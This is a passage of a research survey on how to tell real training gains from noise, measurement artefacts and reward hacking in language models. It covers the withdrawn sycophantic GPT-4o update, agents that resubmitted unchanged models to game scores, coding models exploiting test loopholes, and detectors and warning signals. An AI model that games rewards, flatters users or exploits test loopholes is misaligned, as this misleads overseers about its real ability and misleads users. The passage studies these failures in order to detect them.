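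Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the recipes on new datasets. The best one also worked for judging maths and coding answers, while the other worked only for maths. They also adapted one idea, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, to Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model, so the idea might still work at that scale.

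*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the later experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each behaviour, the agents optimised a combined score from three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but couldn't see the test questions, and a separate program scored the models they trained.

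The combined score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement on each benchmark. A recipe with shares of 0.8 on one benchmark and 0.2 on another would score 0.4, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. A recipe with no improvement on one of them would score zero. This made it harder to earn a high score by improving only the easiest benchmark.

The researchers also kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents. The top recipe beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers then took whichever leading recipe did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and converses with the model. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Petri is the cleaner test because it was not used to choose these recipes.

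Optimising a single benchmark worked much worse. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. Their best recipe achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark they were optimising, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams that worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Every team improved its own benchmark, but its best recipe had almost no effect on average on the other benchmarks. Some rejected recipes produced models that refused nearly everything, which earns a good score on a test of harmful requests. The most extreme of these models answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the 58% minimum that the researchers had set to exclude such models.

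In its research on production training, Anthropic similarly found that training a model on ethical dilemmas that resembled an evaluation reduced misbehaviour on that evaluation, but not on separate automated audits.

### Higher benchmark scores and flatter audit scores

Even with several benchmarks, audit scores improved less towards the top of the leaderboard. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited recipes from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per recipe. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

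| Recipe's place on the benchmark leaderboard | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A recipe from the middle of the ranking captured nearly all of the benefit. It did slightly better than the top recipe on deception, but the difference is well within each score's margin of error of about 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues point out that four recipes per behaviour are too few to tell whether the gains stop or only become too small to detect. The table also compares different recipes rather than successive checkpoints from one run, so it can't show when a developer should have stopped searching.

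Chance may explain some of the flattening. A winning recipe was typically the best of 150 or more, so its benchmark score probably included some luck that wouldn't carry over to the audits. The agents sometimes tried to get lucky on purpose. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. None of the recipes in the main results came from these attempts.

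The search also had harmful side effects that its safeguards mostly failed to prevent. The researchers rejected recipes that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, they could reliably detect only falls of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning recipes, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each fall alone could be noise, but chance is unlikely to have caused all ten.

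In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was now optimising the Petri score directly, whereas Petri had been an independent test of the small models. With Petri as the proxy, the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

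### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The flawed model reached the public in only one of these cases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable responses.

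Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the model with a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. A/B tests compare two versions of a product, here using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The thumbs ratings were therefore part of both the training reward and the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well on both. Similarly, evaluators in earlier experiments accepted more wrong answers from models trained to please them. OpenAI's release process had no separate sycophancy evaluation that could have caught the flattery.

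Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and their hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' unease looks important in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

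The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and change the model's training and standing instructions to discourage sycophancy. In the later post, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

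These posts are good evidence that OpenAI's approval-based tests missed a serious fault, but much weaker evidence about its cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The posts include no measurements of sycophancy during training and no comparison with a version trained without the new reward, so it is unclear whether the thumbs ratings alone would have caused the problem, or whether sycophancy grew steadily during training.

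## Audits of the measurements themselves

OpenAI had no test for the fault its update introduced. Even a test that measures the right thing can be misleading, for example by making a real improvement look like a plateau.

### How small a gain a test can detect

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets 60% of 500 such questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 4.3 points.

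If a developer tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 500 questions, both scores are uncertain, and the margin of error for their difference is about 6.1 points. A true gain of 3 points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, and the better checkpoint would score lower about one time in six.

Testing both checkpoints on the same questions narrows the margin. Questions with the same result at both checkpoints cancel out, and only those whose result changes add to the uncertainty. If the later checkpoint gains g questions and loses l out of n, the margin is

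1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

A checkpoint that gains 28 correct answers and loses 13 is up by 3 points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. With 100 gained and 85 lost, the increase is still 3 points, but the margin is 5.3. Before calling a flat stretch a plateau, a developer should check that the margin is small enough to rule out a gain worth having.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises from the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier or harder. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. In an example from Miller with difficulty spread evenly, averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, and averaging more can remove at most two thirds of it.

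Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 programming tasks. One run's curve stayed above the other's throughout, but the difference could not be distinguished from noise when the scores were treated as independent. Comparing the runs task by task gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Wang also warns that a training curve can't show data noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a smooth curve may still be a poor guide to performance on other questions.

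Developers can estimate how much results would vary between training runs without the expense of repeating a whole run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared ten models with a billion parameters each, trained with different starting values and data orders. The variation between these runs correlated closely with the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which developers usually already have.

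### A model that seems to learn without training

Researchers often track individual problems to find out what a model has learned. This is harder than measuring average accuracy, because chance gains and losses don't cancel out. In an audit of self-training by Xu and colleagues, a frozen model used as a control appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of 200 problems and learn to solve six others.

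They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds. In each round, they collected answers to 256 new problems, kept at most one answer per problem and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. Some runs kept the model's own answers when they matched its majority vote, and others kept them when they matched the answer key. For comparison, further runs used distillation, which here meant training on correct answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b.

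The frozen model should have given the same results in both evaluations because the tests always took the most probable next token. The results differed mainly because the server processes requests in batches, which can slightly alter its calculations. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of 200 results changed between evaluations. With one request at a time, only four changed.

A different error affects claims that a model has learned to solve new problems. A common rule counts a problem as newly reachable if the starting model fails it in all k attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to 60 AIME problems, with 128 attempts at each. The untrained model failed every attempt on 25 of them. When they evaluated the same untrained model again, it solved seven of those 25 once each, so the rule would have counted seven problems as newly reachable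 without any training.

The rule goes wrong because it selects problems that the model failed by bad luck in the first evaluation. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts. It then has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128.

Requiring two correct answers before counting a problem as newly solved does not eliminate false gains. Xu and colleagues had tested the untrained model at the start of every experiment, which gave them 11 evaluations and 110 ordered comparisons between them. Across these comparisons, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unreached problems as newly solved. It would have removed all seven false gains in the single comparison that seemed to validate it, but that result was due to chance. They found that even four evaluations of the untrained model were too few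 to estimate the rule's error rate reliably.

They therefore replaced the threshold with a statistical test. It pools the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and calculates how likely the trained model's result would be if nothing had changed. If the untrained model solved a problem five times in 1,408 attempts, chance alone would give the trained model at least one success in 128 attempts about 40% of the time, but at least four only about 0.4% of the time. The method also corrects for testing 60 problems at once. When Xu and colleagues held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model's, the test found no gains.

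The table gives the results for the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times.

| Source of the training answers | Change in accuracy on all 60 problems | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The model, filtered by majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points | 2, 1 and 0 |
| The model, filtered by the answer key (one run) | +1.8 points | 2 |
| A stronger model, filtered by the answer key (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7 and +15.8 points | 10, 11 and 8 |

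The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both kinds of run trained only on correct answers and differed in where those answers came from. In a further analysis, distillation helped more on rarely solved problems than its larger overall gain would predict. This result fits the idea that self-training mostly sharpens what a model can already do.

The paper doesn't prove that self-training can't add abilities. The difference between distillation and self-training wasn't statistically significant on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. The paper is also inconsistent about those problems. According to its text, self-training produced at most one correct answer in 128 on any of them, but its results show an improvement for two self-training runs, which would require at least two correct answers. All the training was also short and used one model family.

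### False declines and hidden losses

Distillation also produced a decline that could be mistaken for overoptimisation. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 61.0% after one round, then fell to 54.6% by the third. The model had copied its teacher's wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit had risen from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Xu and colleagues therefore don't count the model's losses on these problems as lost ability. On AIME, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, distillation raised accuracy in every run.

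Average accuracy can also hide real losses. Self-training on answers that matched the key raised accuracy on the same 1,163 problems from 55.0% to 60.6%. During training, the model learned 149 problems and lost 106, whereas an untrained model tested equally often typically appeared to lose eight. More than half of the 106 losses were larger than any change in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself. If the gains had been a little smaller, accuracy would have appeared to plateau even though the model had changed a great deal.

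A single run can also give a misleading result. Majority-vote training raised accuracy on a sample of 175 of these problems by 4.0 points in the first run, but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points in two repeats. The first run also gave the best result on AIME, and a researcher who had stopped there would have reported a gain on both tests.

The training statistics weren't a safe substitute for testing. In one run that used the majority vote as a reinforcement learning reward, the share of votes that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds, and the model's answers agreed with each other more often. After the second round's update, 95.6% of its test answers hit the length limit, and accuracy fell from 29.5% to 9.0%.

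### When the reward and the test read answers the same way

Automatic marking starts with a program called an answer extractor, which finds the answer in the model's text. Many training set-ups use the same extractor for the reward and the reported accuracy, so its mistakes affect both.

In a small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a researcher rewarded a model only for putting its final answer inside special tags. The share of answers in this format rose from 0.438 to 1.000 over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the fall happened in the first 20 steps, by which point accuracy was 0.060. Although the experiment used only 50 test problems, the fall is far too large to be sampling error. The experiment also used only one random seed, and larger models may behave differently from this one, which had half a billion parameters.

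The researcher measured accuracy by taking the last number in each answer. A language model judge read 500 answers from the same model to check this method. In an earlier check, the judge's labels had matched a person's on 48 of 50 answers. The published error counts imply the following accuracies for the 500 answers.

| How the program finds the answer | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| It reads only what is inside the tags | 9.2% |
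| It takes the last number in the text | 26.6% |
| It accepts the correct number anywhere in the text | 38.4% |
| A language model judge reads the whole answer | 28.0% |

If a developer uses the tag-reading program for both the reward and the test, the model could triple its measured accuracy, from 9.2% to about 28%, by learning to use tags every time, without solving any more problems. The program that accepts a number anywhere is too lenient, so a model could raise both its reward and its test score by mentioning many numbers, even if its maths doesn't improve.

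In another run, the researcher rewarded the model whenever the correct number appeared anywhere in its answer. Accuracy by the last-number method rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but the use of tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. Scoring only tagged answers would have shown accuracy collapsing to 0.062 or less, although the model had probably improved.

The last-number method agreed best with the judge, but it isn't reliable in every setting. Xu and colleagues rejected it because the last number in a cut-off answer is often an intermediate result. In one of their pilot runs, the method had supplied 78% of the extracted answers.

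The same problem affects much larger models. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) generated answers from released models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, then marked them with extractors copied from public code. The average gain on three multiple-choice tests outside maths was 22.5 points with these extractors. It was only 4.0 points on the same text with an extractor that also recognised answers stated in ordinary sentences.

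The starting models often wrote answers like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models put the letter in a box, as they had learned to do in maths. Lyu attributes 82% of the apparent gain to this change in format, or 77% when language models read the answers instead. On maths problems, both the starting and trained models nearly always used the box, and extractors that read only the box showed almost no such effect.

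The 82% comes from four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, whose starting model already used the box when asked, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Lyu also chose the prompts and extractors for these tests, so the results don't show that 82% of any published gain is false.

### One attempt and many attempts

Even when the extractor works correctly, researchers still have to choose which kind of accuracy to measure. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models for up to five rounds on the models' own answers, which were selected with an answer key. The tasks covered maths, programming and general knowledge. First-answer accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds.

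They then studied one of the models, Mistral-7B, in more detail. For each later round, they collected the test problems that the model now solved but the first-round model had failed. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. They concluded that training had mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

This evidence is stronger for maths than for general knowledge. The general knowledge test is multiple choice with five options, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. The comparison also started from one answer per problem and had no frozen control, so the first-round model had probably failed some of the "improved" problems by chance.

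Wu, Li and Liu found that the diversity of solutions fell over the rounds, whether measured by wording, meaning or equations. They also trained the model on school maths and tested it on harder algebra. Accuracy on the algebra fell when later rounds included fine-tuning on correct answers. It rose when those rounds used only preference training, which contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones, but the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems widened. They take this to mean that the model improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Their measure can't establish that, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest problems. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 21% on the hardest, the measure would worsen from 0.67 to 0.72 even though accuracy had improved on both.

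In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) explains how training on correct answers can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. The losses are concentrated on problems the starting model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Updates from other problems can then make the correct solution even rarer. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its starting behaviour on such problems. In three runs, it improved both single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy compared with ordinary training.

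*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further and argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. Its theory assumes that a model uses the same fixed set of strategies for all problems, so making one strategy more likely must make others less likely. In practice, pass@k doesn't always fall at the values of k that researchers test. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Reinforcement learning raised the share of test problems it solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%.

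The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and the reverse was true of only one. Some of the 33 may be lucky successes like those of the frozen Qwen3-8B, but chance alone would produce similar numbers in both directions, so the gain is almost certainly real. The starting model was still improving at 256 attempts, so it might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

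### Better accuracy from a meaningless reward

Accuracy can also rise when the reward is unrelated to it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and tested it on 500 maths problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's majority answer | +27.1 points |
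| A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 points |
| Chance, with half of all answers rewarded | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 points |

Accuracy climbed while the random reward averaged 0.5 throughout training, which is the reverse of decoupling. The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, training on rewards other than correctness changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

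Shao and colleagues point out that the Qwen maths models often write Python code as part of their reasoning, even though they can't run it. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 points, so it can't explain the whole gain from random rewards.

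They trace the shift to clipping, a common rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards raise and lower a token's probability equally often, but in this account the limit makes training favour what the model already tends to write.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the size of this effect and found it too small for a model to learn anything useful from it. They also saw gains from random rewards in some Llama models. Their explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

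Memorisation is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each test problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the set, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch such a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Part of the gain may also come from a poor baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the usual evaluation underestimates the Qwen model's starting accuracy because of a mismatch between training and testing.

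In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't explain the gains. They also trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more on average, so the number of mistakes rewarded by chance can't fully explain the improvement.

Those averages don't show how rarely a random reward can help. When both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. But its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

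In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. They infer that the instruction prompts useful habits that some random updates then strengthen. Formatting could account for part of the gain, because the instruction also specified how to write the final answer.

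*Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. Whatever the cause, early gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B are weak evidence that the model is learning anything from the reward. Shafayat and colleagues used this model in their self-training experiments. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the majority answer beat a random reward by only 5.7 points, so much of the early improvement from self-training might have happened with almost any reward.

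## Checks that rule out degenerate shortcuts

A rising success score and stalled accuracy can't show whether the model has found a shortcut. Once a frozen control has ruled out noise, a developer can test for particular shortcuts. Each test needs a comparison, so the table gives the result to expect if the model isn't using that shortcut.

| Shortcut | What it looks like | Test that exposes it | Result that clears the model |
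|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | The same answer appears on unrelated prompts | Spread of answers across prompts; reward after shuffling the prompts | Answers vary about as much as the correct ones do, and shuffling cuts the reward to chance level |
| Shortening or repetition | Responses shrink to a few words or fill up with a repeated phrase | Length and entropy curves, plus reading a sample | Length and repetition stay steady, or any change comes with better answers |
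| Format without content | Nearly every response has the right tags or box | A second, independent answer extractor | Both extractors show a similar gain |
| Flattery of one verifier | Responses praise themselves or sound more confident | A held-out verifier; edits that change style but not substance | The held-out verifier confirms most of the gain, and style edits barely change the score |
| Memorised items | High scores on familiar questions only | Fresh or rewritten questions | The gain over the starting model is about as large on the new questions |
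| Information that bypasses the input | Correct answers that depend on a clue outside the intended input | A baseline denied the input | The baseline does no better than chance |
| Private code between cooperating models | Messages help the partner model but are false or meaningless to anyone else | Paraphrased messages; a separately trained reader | Paraphrases work nearly as well, and so does the new reader |

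Each result clears the model of one shortcut only.

### Answers that ignore the question

When training rewards agreement with the majority answer, the shuffling test compares each response with the majority answer to a different problem. On maths problems with many possible answers, a healthy model might match 2% of the time. A model that has collapsed to a constant answer would match every time, so shuffling wouldn't reduce its reward. On multiple-choice questions with four equally common answers, even a healthy model would match 25% of the time. The test doesn't require known correct answers, whereas measuring the gap between self-consistency and accuracy does.

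Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a subtler failure called template collapse. An agent's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the prompt. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, which can miss this failure. The total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies across responses to the same prompt, and entropy curves usually track this quantity. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much can be inferred from the reasoning about which prompt produced it.

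Suppose a model picks one of eight stock paragraphs at random, whatever the prompt. The total variety is 3 bits, all of it within prompts, and the mutual information between prompt and output is zero. A second model gives each of eight equally common prompts its own paragraph. The total is again 3 bits, but all of it is mutual information. The usual entropy curve would show 3 bits for the first model and 0 for the second, although only the second responds to the prompt.

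One check estimates mutual information by calculating the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then testing whether the prompt that produced the reasoning gives it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, this test would identify the correct prompt about 1.6% of the time if the model had fully collapsed. One version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, which is strong enough for it to serve as a warning but not to replace accuracy. The correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

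The matching test can also miss a model that gives the same final answer to every problem. The model that correctly calculated the mass of sucrose and then answered 0 would pass, because its reasoning clearly belonged to that problem. A developer should therefore check final answers separately.

Template collapse seems to start with prompts whose sampled responses all earn similar rewards. For these prompts, the reward has little influence on the update, while the penalties that keep the model varied and close to its starting point stay just as strong. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards made the model's reasoning depend more on the prompt and improved performance.

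Shorter responses or lower entropy don't by themselves indicate a shortcut, because a model may also become more concise or more certain as it improves. To check whether padding raises the reward, a developer can delete repeated passages and score the responses again. If the reward falls although the answers haven't changed, the repetition was raising it.

### Gains that depend on one verifier

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model with a rubric-based reward, then used a held-out check in which two judges from different model families scored the answers without the rubric. The judges' scores ranked the training methods in the same order as the study's retrieval measures. The judges disagreed on about 12% of items in all eight runs, which the paper presents as evidence that they score independently. But two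 judges could disagree that often and still both overrate long answers.

A held-out verifier must also be strict enough to reject bad answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible verifiers with their panel, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit on 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly refused it on 1.0%, while the figures for GPT-5 were 4.4% and 3.0%. A verifier as lenient as Qwen3-30B-A3B would be little help in detecting whether another verifier's scores were inflated.

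Even a strong verifier can't make up for a faulty rubric. In the same study's medical runs, overall quality, rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one.

### Old questions, hidden clues and private codes

Rewritten questions can be harder than the originals, so a lower score on them doesn't prove memorisation. The developer should instead compare how much training raised the score on each set. Suppose the starting model scores 50% on the original questions and 45% on the rewritten ones, and the trained model scores 70% and 48%. Training added 20 points on the originals but only 3 on the rewrites, so most of the gain depended on the familiar versions.

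A benchmark's held-out questions may be too similar to its training questions to reveal a shortcut. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) introduces the Oracle Performance Gap, which compares a model trained on a benchmark's training questions with one trained directly on its test questions. The two performed almost equally well. This may not mean that the first model had learned a general skill, because models trained with existing methods still struggled with unfamiliar kinds of question, changes in difficulty and counterfactual scenarios.

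A model can also answer correctly for the wrong reason. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in real chest X-rays. They selected the images so that the X-ray beam always passed front to back for patients with enlarged hearts and back to front for the others. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern, accuracy fell to about 40%.

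A baseline that used only the direction of the beam would have scored 100% on the validation images, so the model's 97.9% was no evidence that it used the heart. But a model that used only the direction would have scored close to zero on the reversed images. This one scored higher, so it had probably learned something about hearts too. If a baseline does well without the input, the test can't show whether a model uses the input or only the clue, and the developer needs examples in which the clue points to the wrong answer.

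Two models that train together can develop a private code, which may explain the false names and numbers in natural language autoencoders. Paraphrasing breaks a code that depends on exact wording or word order, but not one that depends on meaning. If "Paris" always stands for Lyon, an accurate paraphrase will still mention Paris. A reader that never trained with the writer would take the word literally and get the city wrong.

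The new reader mustn't learn from the writer's messages, or it could learn the code too. It may also do badly because it is a weaker reader. Testing it on accurate messages written by people would show how much of the drop comes from this weakness.

### How well automatic detectors work

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six automatic detectors and tested them in 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and robot control. One detector tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true score over 50 time steps. It raises an alarm if the correlation falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training.

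A later version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), adds perturbation tests. These tests change a feature that shouldn't affect an answer's score, such as its formatting, and keep the content the same. If the score changes a lot, the model may have gained reward through formatting. The gain in reward is more likely to be real if the score changes only when the content does.

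Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that trigger one. The 2026 version reports the following figures.

| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in simulated environments | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 74.2% | 78.6% |

More than a fifth of the detectors' alarms were false, and the detectors missed about a fifth of cases. The 2025 version reported the same figures for reinforcement learning before the perturbation tests existed, so the figures can't show how much the new tests help. The researchers also set the detection thresholds on the same 2,156 expert-labelled episodes they used to measure performance, though they used cross-validation to limit the bias.

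Precision would be lower in a run where hacking was rare. If 30% of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the reinforcement learning figures would imply false alarms on about 10% of honest episodes. At that rate, about one alarm in seven would be correct in a run where only 2% of episodes involved hacking.

Correlation tracking also requires the true score, so it can't replace measuring the target metric. It can raise false alarms in the benign form of Goodhart's law, where the correlation weakens while the true score keeps rising.

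An AI agent can also search the training logs for shortcuts. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge's score, then gave an agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and final scores, but not the scores without those biases. The agent compared early and late responses, identified a possible shortcut, measured how common it was and narrowed down when it began.

In six runs with reward hacking, the best version of this agent misidentified the step at which the hacking began by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from a single run, in which the model adopted the rewarded format gradually. Simpler monitors that evaluated each step's reasoning in isolation missed three of the six cases, even when given the scores. A blessing at the end of one response may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when blessings appear in more responses over time.

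General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs, but some were far off about when it began. One put the start of self-praise at step 158 instead of step 460. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so we can't use it to estimate a false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one added bias, whereas a real judge may have several.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model judge and a check for edited test files on programming tasks. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, hidden tests exposed large gaps. The results may differ because a hidden test can show that a program fails, but telling a shortcut from an ordinary bug still requires reading the code.

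### Warnings before hacking becomes common

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looks for signs that a model is about to start hacking. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The model's score on these tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the full tests peaked at 0.49, then fell to 0.12.

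At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how it exploited any gap in the tests. Two other language models graded the replies. The warning score was the share of hacked solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

| Event | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
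| The model starts to recognise whether solutions are correct | 27 |
| It starts to predict whether the tests will accept them | 47 |
| Its own score on the full tests peaks | 100 |
| It starts to explain how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| The warning score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Hacks make up at least 25% of its solutions | 164 |

The warning came about 40 steps before hacking was common, but about 24 steps after the true score had peaked. A developer who measured the true score regularly might have noticed the problem sooner. The earliest signs are also hard to act on, because developers want a coding model to recognise correct solutions anyway.

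The warning score helped predict future hacking. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high warning scores led to a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for low scores. However, the test requires examples of the hacks, so it works best for loopholes the developer already knows about. The evidence also comes only from programming tasks.

Beigi and colleagues then took a copy of the model at step 180 and rewarded it for passing the full tests. Hacking fell from 40% of solutions to 3%, but the warning score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the old reward, and hacking rose to 25% within 22 steps. So a low rate of hacking after a developer fixes a reward doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to hack.

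Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict failure from training statistics alone. A small image model learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a coloured pixel in the corner of each training image indicated the answer. A simple classifier used nine statistics from the previous 100 steps, such as the model's loss, confidence and gradient size, to predict whether a lasting accuracy gap of more than 5 points would open within 200 steps between images with the pixel and images without it.

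| Statistics used | Accuracy on new runs of the same kind of model | Accuracy on a different kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Parameters and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
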